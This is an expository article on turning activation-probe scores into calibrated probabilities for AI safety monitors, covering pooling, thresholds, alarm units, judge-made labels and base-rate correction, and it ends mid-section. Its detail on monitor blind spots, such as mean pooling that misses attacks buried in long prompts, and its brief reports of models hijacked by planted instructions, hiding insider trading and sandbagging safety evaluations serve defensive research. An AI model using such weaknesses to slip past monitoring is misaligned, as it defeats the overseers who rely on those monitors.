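# Turning activation probe scores into calibrated probabilities for runtime safety monitors

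## Probe scores and the decisions a monitor makes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as the model runs and returns a number, the score, for some property of the text. In safety monitoring, that property is usually a kind of harm, such as a user seeking help with a cyber attack or the model starting to provide it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a tool for studying what the layers of a neural network represent. AI companies have since adopted them as monitors, mainly because they add little computation when the monitored model already has to compute its activations to answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost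 no extra computation.

The monitor is the whole system around the probe. It uses the probe's score to decide whether to let a session continue, block it, send it for a closer check or log it. If an operator knew that one in fifty sessions with a given score was harmful, they could weigh that harm against the disruption of interrupting forty-nine innocent users. A raw score doesn't allow this comparison because it only ranks sessions by how suspicious they are. Calibration means converting the score into a probability that is accurate in deployment.

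### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand of them. These are the activations. Write x for the activations of one token at one chosen layer. A linear probe has a weight for each entry of x, collected in a vector w, and one further number b, the bias. Its score is

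s = w·x + b,

that is, each activation times its weight, summed, plus the bias. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds, which is why papers on probes often call the raw score a logit.

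To train the probe, researchers run the model on texts labeled harmful or benign and store the activations. They then fit w and b so that σ(s) is close to 1 on harmful texts and close to 0 on benign ones. They usually do this by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. This is ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

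A monitor needs one score for the whole text, so the scores of its tokens have to be pooled. The simplest method is to take their mean. Another is to take the maximum, which is the score of the most suspicious token. A compromise is to smooth the scores along the text with a moving average, which reduces the effect of a single outlier, and the monitor can then use the highest smoothed value. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. It trains a second vector q and takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights proportional to e^(q·x).

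The choice of pooling method can greatly change how many attacks a probe misses and how many false alarms it raises. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for cyber misuse on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, some with an attack request buried in harmless code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks, because the average included so many harmless tokens that the harmful ones barely affected it. A probe trained the same way but pooled with the maximum of a moving average missed under 2%, but its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts was nearly 14%, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe. Maximum-style pooling doesn't always detect more accurately, either. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), mean and attention probes did better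 than the maximum at finding conversations in which a lot is at stake, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers' explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a request for malware can sit in one sentence.

Researchers also use two other raw signals. One is a difference-of-means projection, which measures how far a new activation lies along the direction from the average benign activation to the average harmful one. In 2024 Anthropic used a similar method to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. Anthropic computed the direction from the difference in activations between a yes and a no answer to one generic question, whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. Detectors of this kind reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below) above 99%, and Anthropic needed no information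 about the trigger to build them.

The other signal comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) used a dictionary of about half a million features, with 64 active per token. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's maximum over the text, kept the thousand or so features whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression on those. This beat probes on raw activations, though they note that earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Feature activations and projections come in arbitrary units, so they need a calibration map at least as much as a probe's score does.

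### What monitors do with the score

The simplest rule compares the score with a threshold. In Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, the system can run a mitigation if the score is above the threshold and otherwise continues generating. They chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with weight 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

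OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can pause an answer but can't block it on their own. They run on two of the three models in that family, Sol and Terra. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check looks at the content. If the check confirms harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the stream resumes. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

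*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe. The probe takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a second stage that takes more. A flag from the probe alone never produces a refusal. In a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without acting on it, the full cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic.

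How a monitor can use a probe score depends on timing. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside production servers, distinguishes inline probes, which can abort a generation, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. An inline probe needs a threshold that the operator trusts at the moment of generation. A human or a slower model can review an asynchronous probe's scores later.

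### Error rates, ranking and a running example

Two rates describe a threshold's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

From here on, the example is an invented service that handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. After pooling, each session has one probe score. Benign and harmful sessions each have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for benign sessions and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of about 95%. Raising it to 3 cuts the FPR to 0.13% and the TPR to 84%. Precision, the share of alarms raised on harmful sessions, depends heavily on how many sessions are harmful, but the FPR and TPR do not.

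AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a benign one. In the running example the difference between two such scores has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 4/√2, or about 0.998. Real probes rarely look this good.

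A monitor can perform poorly despite a high AUROC. AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and benign cases, but when few false alarms are allowed, the detection rate depends on the few highest-scoring benign cases. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the result is not a precise estimate of the detection rate, but it is still far below what most readers would expect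 from that AUROC.

### Ranking without calibration

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out to be harmful. For example, one in five cases given a probability of 0.2 should be harmful. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. The next example compares three ways of turning the scores of four invented cases into probabilities.

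| Case | Score s | σ(s) | σ(2s) | σ(s − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Harmful | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Benign | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Harmful | 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

There are four ways to pair a harmful case with a benign one, and the harmful case scores higher in three of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.75 in every column, and any other strictly increasing transformation would not change it. But the probability given to the last case ranges from 0.12 to 0.998 across the columns. The same cases also trigger alarms if the threshold is transformed along with the scores, so a team can use a threshold for months without learning that its probabilities are wrong. Conversely, a monitor that gave every session in the running example a probability of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

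The word "calibrated" causes some confusion because it can also describe how a threshold was set. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, built at Reflection AI, that detects 93.1% of harmful passages when "calibrated" to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces. "Calibrated" here refers only to the choice of threshold, so we can't tell from it whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm.

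A probe for insecure code can rank functions usefully and still be far from a usable detector. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on pairs of Python functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The main test used 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. Across five open-weight models, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61 to 67% of pairs, a modest but real improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they usually gave the same answer for both functions.

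In practice, however, a reviewer has only one function and no fixed version to compare it with. Suppose one vulnerable function scores 2.0 and its fix 1.6, while another scores −0.5 and its fix −0.9. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the second vulnerability also flags the first function's fix. Comparing a function with its own fix cancels out the other differences between functions that affect their scores, but applying a single threshold to all functions does not. Wiryadi therefore names a calibrated detector with an absolute threshold as the main step toward deployment.

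### Why the sigmoid's output is not a deployment probability

Papers on probes often present σ(s) as a probability. It estimates how likely an example with these activations is to be labelled harmful, if the example comes from the same mix as the training data. Live traffic is a different mix. Tillman and Mossing always balanced the harmful and benign examples in training, and Alfano and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in the training loss. Both are sensible ways to learn a direction from few harmful examples, but logistic regression absorbs the odds of harm in its training data into the bias b. A probe trained either way therefore starts from even odds, while no real service gets as many harmful sessions as benign ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports, however, that with one to ten harmful examples, training on many benign ones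 works better on average than balancing. A team that followed this advice would get a different bias, and therefore different probabilities for the same sessions.

Fitting distorts the scale of the scores as well as the offset. With several thousand activations per token and perhaps a few thousand labelled texts, a linear probe can often separate its training classes perfectly. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the weights grow, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 and makes them overconfident on new data. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, counters this by shrinking scores toward the middle, sometimes too far. The setting C in the standard software is the inverse of the penalty's strength and defaults to 1. Tillman and Mossing found 0.001 best for raw activations. Wiryadi chose the configuration with the highest AUROC in cross-validation, which gave 0.01 for all five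 models, but AUROC measures only ranking, not the scale of the probabilities. Because overfitting and regularisation pull in opposite directions, held-out data is needed to tell whether a given probe is overconfident or underconfident.

Pooling token scores adds an error that depends on text length. Suppose the token scores of a harmless text were independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of 100 scores would average about 2.5, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9, which the sigmoid maps to 0.92 and 0.98. Real token scores are correlated, which reduces the effect, but a monitor that takes the maximum still tends to give longer harmless sessions higher scores.

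The training examples are also less ambiguous than what users send. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, and removed those whose stakes the same model rated as middling or rated with low confidence. This filtering gives clean labels, but it removes the ambiguous cases for which a well-calibrated probability would be in the middle of the range. To find the cases on which the probe was least certain, they took those with scores nearest the median instead of nearest 0.5, citing imperfect calibration.

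In the running example, passing a raw score of 2.33 through the sigmoid gives 0.91. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign sessions, the correct probability at that score would be 0.79. On the service's live traffic, where one session in ten thousand is harmful, it is well under 1%.

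## Deciding what event and what unit the probability refers to

To check whether a probability of 0.8 is right, an operator collects the cases that received it and counts how many turned out harmful. The operator must first define the event, such as a harmful request or harmful help from the model, and choose when the probe reads the activations. The operator also needs a rule for labelling cases and an alarm unit, which is whatever one alarm counts against: a token, a passage, a request, a session or a whole task. If any of these changes, the same score may need a different probability.

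### The event and the moment of scoring

Suppose a user asks an agent to wipe a company's billing records and the agent refuses. The session contains a harmful request but no harmful assistance, so a monitor that detects harmful requests should give it a high probability, and one that detects harmful assistance should give it a low probability. Published probes differ in which event they detect and when they produce a score.

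| Probe | Event | When it scores | What carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | The prompt asks for help with a cyber attack | Once the prompt is in | Prompt |
| Cunningham and colleagues (Constitutional Classifiers++) | The exchange contains content that calls for a refusal | At every token | Exchange |
| Gao | The agent carries out an instruction planted in a tool's output | After the agent reads that output, before it acts | One attempt at a task |
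| Alfano and colleagues | A passage requests or gives harmful cyber help | At every token | Passage |

A monitor can also report on more than one event. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation right after replying. They record separately whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and whether Claude refused.

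The moment of scoring matters because a text can start innocently and turn harmful later. In the training data for Constitutional Classifiers++, each exchange has a single label, but the probe outputs a score at every token. At token 50, that score could be the chance that the text so far is harmful or the chance that the exchange will end up harmful. Training every token equally on the exchange's label would push the probe toward the second meaning. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, which lets the probe give an innocent opening a very low score even if the exchange later turns harmful. This suits a monitor that shouldn't interrupt innocent openings, but the score at token 50 is therefore not a forecast for the whole exchange.

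When the event is a future action, uncertainty remains even if the probe extracts all the information in the activations. Gao ran each test case up to ten times with some randomness in the agent's outputs. In 31 of 82 cases, the agent obeyed the planted instruction in some attempts and not in others, so the right probability for those cases is strictly between 0 and 1.

### How false alarms compound

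Operators usually pay for false alarms by the session or task, while a probe may have many chances to raise one within it. Let a benign session contain n chances, each with false positive rate p. If the chances are independent, the session gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the session's false positive rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 5%, this comes to 22.6% over five chances, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

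The chances for an alarm within a session are rarely independent, since a topic that looks suspicious in one message often looks suspicious in the next. Without independence, the session rate can lie anywhere between p and min(1, np). It can't be below p, because an alarm at the first chance is enough to flag the session. It can't exceed np, because the probability of at least one alarm is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. The rate is p if all n alarms always go off together, and np if no session ever has more than one. Gao concludes that more data on single rows can't settle the rate for whole units, so it has to be measured on whole units.

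The invented service from the previous section gives each session one score, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign sessions, about 10,000 a day. Suppose it instead scored each of 20 requests per session, with the same distributions and threshold, and raised an alarm if any request crossed the threshold. If the scores were independent, it would flag 18.2% of benign sessions, or about 182,000 a day. To return to 1%, the service would have to raise the threshold to about 3.29, which would lower the chance of catching a single harmful request from 95% to 76%.

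The unit can also be larger than one run. An agent that fails at a task may try again, and each attempt is another chance for the monitor to interrupt it. Gao grouped the same recorded runs into sets of one, three, five or ten attempts per case and set a new threshold for each grouping. With false alarms limited to 5%, a comparison monitor that didn't use activations detected 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt but only 5% with ten. Both figures are rough because the groups contained only 14 and 38 unsafe cases. Still, a threshold set for single attempts can't be reused for an agent that retries.

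### From token scores to a session probability

Multiplying or averaging token probabilities does not give the probability that a session is harmful, even if the token probabilities are well calibrated. Assuming independence, multiplying them gives the probability that every token is harmful, which is close to zero for almost any long text. Averaging them dilutes a short attack, as mean pooling does.

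A more sensible attempt computes one minus the product of the chances that each token is harmless. For 1,000 tokens rated 0.001 each, this gives 63%. But those ratings may all reflect one doubt about the conversation, in which case the session's probability is still 0.001. The token scores alone can't show whether this is so. The score at token 10 is also based on less text than the score at token 1,000, and later text can clear up an earlier suspicion.

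Using the highest token probability as the session's probability also fails. Suppose the highest token probability is 0.8 in each of 21 sessions. One session is harmful and has 80 tokens rated 0.8, while the other 20 are benign and have one such token each. Since 80 of these 100 tokens come from the harmful session, 0.8 is perfectly calibrated as the probability that a token comes from a harmful session. But only one of the 21 sessions is harmful, so the probability that a session with this maximum is harmful is about 5%.

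The maximum, which also tends to rise with session length, therefore needs its own calibration on whole sessions of realistic length. For each labelled session, the operator computes the maximum exactly as the live monitor would, then uses these values to fit the calibration map or set the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set a threshold this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using it to turn a stream of step-by-step signals into a single verdict on the output. Smoothing the logits over a sliding window, as Cunningham and colleagues do during training, doesn't remove the need for this step, and changing the window requires a new calibration.

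### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues had to make all of these choices when they built the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It updates a summary of the conversation at each token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one.

Its data are traces, full records of an agent's conversations, including reasoning and tool calls. The training set has 52,387 of them, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Roughly half come from deployment, a third from an automated red-teaming system that attacks the agent in real or simulated environments, and the rest from two vendors. A language model divides each trace into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. A judge labels every chunk separately, so a refusal can count as benign even though the request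 before it was harmful. An agent's reasoning and the tool call it leads to can share a chunk, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as a correct detection.

The researchers set the thresholds in two steps. Benign requests and benign assistance have different score distributions, so they first found a reference threshold for each role at a fixed false positive rate per chunk. A chunk's margin is its highest token score minus the reference threshold for its role, and a trace's score is its largest margin. For example, with made-up reference thresholds of 1.0 for requests and 2.0 for assistance, a trace with a request scoring 1.9 and an assistance chunk scoring 2.5 has margins of 0.9 and 0.5, so the trace scores 0.9. They then added one offset to both thresholds, chosen so that the monitor flags at most 5% of benign validation traces. They tuned the offset on traces because one false alarm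 is enough to disrupt a legitimate session. The first step is needed because the target for traces doesn't determine the gap between the two thresholds. The researchers did not compare other ways of setting that gap.

At this setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. A text monitor, the language model Kimi K3 prompted with the same cyber policy, detected 72.7%. The gap nearly disappeared on traces, where the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. Harmful traces had about nine harmful chunks on average, and catching any one of them is enough to flag the trace. At this setting, the probe's accuracy on chunks would therefore help an operator who wants to steer the model away from harm passage by passage a lot, but would be much less useful to one who reviews flagged sessions afterwards. With the budget at 1% of benign traces, the probe also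 detected more harmful traces than Kimi K3, 80.2% compared with 64.9%.

A probe can detect a harmful trace too late. Of the 2,828 harmful traces, the probe's first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795. The probe raised no alarm in the remaining 168.

The false positive rate depends even more on the unit. These four figures all describe the same probe at the same thresholds:

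| Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Chunks in wholly benign traces | 0.80% |
| Benign traces | 5.44% |
| All benign chunks | 10.83% |
| Benign chunks in harmful traces | 21.0% |

Benign traces average about 13 chunks, judging by these figures. If they all had that length and false alarms were independent, about 10% of benign traces would be flagged, nearly twice the observed rate. Flagged benign traces must therefore contain about two flagged chunks on average. Variation in length may explain part of this, but the false alarms also seem to cluster in certain conversations.

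The unit used in training also matters. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one on chunk labels and the other on a single label per trace. They compared the probes by the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the probe trained on chunks scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, and the one trained on traces scored 0.641. The probe trained on traces was slightly better at ranking whole traces, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

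### Labels that come from a judge

All the labels in the Iris corpus come from a language-model judge. For each chunk, the judge works through a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy, using the conversation up to that point. When an answer is uncertain, it goes on to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if all reachable outcomes agree. The researchers exclude unlabeled chunks from both the training loss and the evaluation.

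Only 99 of about 117,000 chunks in the test set are lost this way, so leaving them out barely affects the measured rates. But 80 of the 99 are requests from deployment, which suggests that ambiguous requests are more common in real use than in the synthetic data, and the live monitor has to score those too. Agreement between branches also doesn't guarantee that a label is right. When the researchers inspected flagged chunks that the judge had labelled benign in harmful traces, many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed. They kept the labels, so the 21.0% in the table probably overstates the true false positive rate.

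Because the same judging process labelled the training, validation and test data, the 93.1% detection rate measures agreement with that process. Training on the judge's verdicts also gives the probe an advantage over Kimi K3, which saw only the policy. Alfano and colleagues point out that a probe can beat a classifier that makes a single call per chunk without being better than the more elaborate process that produced the probe's labels.

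Zhang and colleagues also measure detection against another classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful. Harm that both systems miss doesn't lower this figure, and harm that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm. The second case could matter in practice, because they report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

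A little algebra shows how judge errors affect a probability. Let p be the true probability of harm at some score, t the share of harmful cases that the judge labels harmful, and f the share of benign cases that it labels harmful. If the judge's errors don't depend on the score once the truth is known, a probe calibrated to the judge will output

r = t·p + f·(1 − p).

If a judge has t = 95% and f = 0.1%, the probe outputs 0.76 where the true probability is 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes. The relative error is much larger across all of the example service's traffic. The judge correctly labels 95 of the 100 harmful sessions but also labels about 1,000 benign ones harmful. The probe's average probability is then about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate of 0.0001, even though the probe agrees perfectly with the judge.

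Solving the equation for p gives the correction p = (r − f)/(t − f), which works only if t and f are known and constant across scores. They probably aren't constant, because a judge is more likely to misread a penetration test than a recipe, and a probe will tend to score the penetration test higher too. It is safer to have experts label a random sample of sessions at different scores, with extra sessions near the threshold, and compare their labels with the judge's.

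### Keeping related cases together

The training, calibration and test sets should not share identical or closely related cases. A probe fits its training examples better than new ones, so benign training examples tend to score lower than new benign examples, and harmful ones higher than new harmful examples. If the calibration set contains near-copies of training examples, the probe will appear to separate the classes better than it will on new traffic.

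In the running example, suppose half of the benign calibration sessions are close copies of training sessions and score one point lower on average than new benign sessions. The threshold that flags 1% of this mixed set is about 2.08, but it flags 1.9% of new benign sessions, almost double the intended rate. A test set with the same mix of copies would not reveal the error.

Sessions can be related even after exact duplicates are removed, because several may come from one user, one task or one prompt template. The red-teaming system behind the Iris corpus can also return to an earlier checkpoint and try another continuation, which can produce traces with the same opening. Alfano and colleagues therefore assign each group of conversations defined in the source data to a single split. When they estimate uncertainty, they resample whole groups, since ten variants of one attack are less informative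 than ten separate attacks.

Published splits do not always meet this standard. In a benchmark for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set, 52 of them in the part Gao had set aside for calibration. Measuring the effect of this overlap required identifying the repeated requests and running the test again without them. The effect was small in this case. At the 5% budget, the activation probe detected 71.9% of refusals on the full test set and 70.7% on the requests that were new.

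Kramár and colleagues go beyond separating prompts and draw the validation and test sets from different distributions, so they never tune a threshold on the kind of data they use to evaluate it.

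## Base rates and what an alarm means

When an alarm goes off, the operator wants to know the chance that the session is harmful. That chance depends on both the monitor's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of sessions in deployment that are harmful. The operator therefore can't calculate it from the error rates alone, even after measuring them on clean labels and separate data.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

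Suppose a service has N sessions and a fraction π of them are harmful. The monitor flags TPR·πN harmful sessions and FPR·(1 − π)N benign ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 flags about 95 of the 100 harmful sessions and about 10,000 (1%) of the 999,900 benign ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign sessions, the same threshold would have a precision of 99%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that if nearly every case in a test set is positive, even a badly broken detector looks flawless.

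The rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by TPR/FPR, which is about 95 in the running example. Since the odds start at 1 to 9,999, an alarm would have to multiply them by about 10,000 to be right half the time. Real probes can be much weaker than the invented one in the example. Gao's refusal probe detected 70.7% of refusals on new requests and flagged 1.8% of the other requests, so its alarms multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 39.

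Published evaluations rarely use realistic base rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect when planted instructions have taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then tested several detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each true alarm. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

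Alarms with low precision can still be useful. A flagged session in the running example is 94 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, so the probe works well as a filter. Suppose a second classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% checked the flagged sessions. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, just under half of the sessions it flagged would be harmful. Two classifiers tend to share some mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.

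### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy, is the mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence about one case while ignoring how common it is in general. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have been 5.4 times as high in the second group, but the average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. People did use the base rates when they had no sketch, answering 30% and 70%. But when they read a sketch written to reveal nothing about the man's profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%.

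*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) studied a problem about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. In a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness says that the cab was green. The witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was green are 0.15/0.85 × 0.8/0.2 = 12/17, a probability of 41%. The median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant to the case. Bar-Hillel also cites Lykken's 1975 warning that even a highly accurate polygraph is likely to give wrong verdicts if a company tests its whole workforce and only a few employees are guilty.

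Someone who concludes from a monitor's 1% false positive rate (FPR) that its alarms are 99% reliable is ignoring the base rate. Axelsson warned about this mistake in computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is hostile. Even if a detector caught every hostile record, its FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that FPR, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% would only reduce precision from 66% to 58%, so the FPR matters far more for precision than the detection rate does.

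People may stop trusting a monitor whose precision is low, even if it raises few enough alarms for them to check. Axelsson considered a limit of 100 false alarms a day, which a security officer might have time to check. There would be at most two real alarms a day alongside them, and Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore every alarm. Citing studies of industrial plant operators, Axelsson suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

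### An average alarm and a borderline one

Precision is an average over all the sessions above the threshold, and the borderline ones are much less likely to be harmful than the highest-scoring ones. For a session with a known score s, Bayes' rule multiplies the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among harmful sessions than among benign ones:

odds of harm at score s = π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s),

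where f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of the scores in the harmful and benign classes. For the two bell curves of the running example, the likelihood ratio is e^(4s − 8). At a score of 2.33 it is only about 3.7, so the probability of harm is about 0.04%. The average alarm at that threshold is about 25 times more likely to be real. The gap remains at stricter thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged | Precision | Probability of harm exactly at the threshold |
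|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 3.00 | 84 | 1,350 | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 3.87 | 55 | 54 | 50% | 15% |
| 4.30 | 38 | 8.5 | 82% | 50% |

An operator who wants at least half of all alarms to be real can set the threshold at 3.87 and catch 55 harmful sessions a day. An operator who wants every flagged session to be more likely harmful than not needs a threshold of 4.30, which catches only 38. People can easily confuse these goals because both can be described as "at least 50% likely to be harmful". The right choice depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed harmful sessions.

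### Correcting for the training mix

A probe trained on balanced classes starts from even odds of harm, but an operator who knows the deployment base rate can correct its probabilities without retraining. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives, for training and deployment in turn,

logit in training = ln(π_train/(1 − π_train)) + ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s)),

logit in deployment = ln(π_deploy/(1 − π_deploy)) + ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s)).

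The likelihood ratio is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

logit in deployment = logit in training − ln(π_train/(1 − π_train)) + ln(π_deploy/(1 − π_deploy)).

The operator subtracts the training log-odds of harm and adds the deployment log-odds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the equivalent formula for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

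With balanced training data, or a loss that weights the classes equally, the term to subtract is zero. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the term to add is −9.21. A probe output of 0.99 has a logit of 4.60, which becomes −4.61 after the correction, or a probability of about 1%. The probe would have to output 0.9999 to indicate a 50% chance of harm in deployment. Axelsson illustrates the fallacy using a medical test with the same arithmetic. If a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

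The operator has to subtract the log-odds that the training procedure actually used. If the probe was trained on 10 harmful and 1,000 benign examples without reweighting them, those log-odds are −4.61, so the full correction is only about −4.6. Applying −9.21 instead would make the probe's odds of harm a hundred times too low.

The correction moves every logit by the same amount, so it leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged and can't repair a probe whose scores are on the wrong scale. Suppose overfitting has doubled a probe's logits, so that it outputs 0.99 when the correct probability on balanced data is 0.91. After the correction, it gives 1% when the true probability in deployment is 0.1%. The operator should make sure the probe is calibrated on the training mix before correcting for the base rate.

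The correction also assumes label shift, meaning that the base rate changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates this assumption with medical diagnosis. During a pneumonia outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. For a monitor, the assumption would fit if more people tried a familiar kind of attack, but not if attackers found a new method or the service gained a new group of legitimate users.

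A change in benign traffic can matter as much as a change in the base rate. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", benign sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all benign traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it were hard. Correcting for the base rate would not account for this difference, because the base rate is the same in both cases.

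### The precision of a deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception by the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The test cases included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

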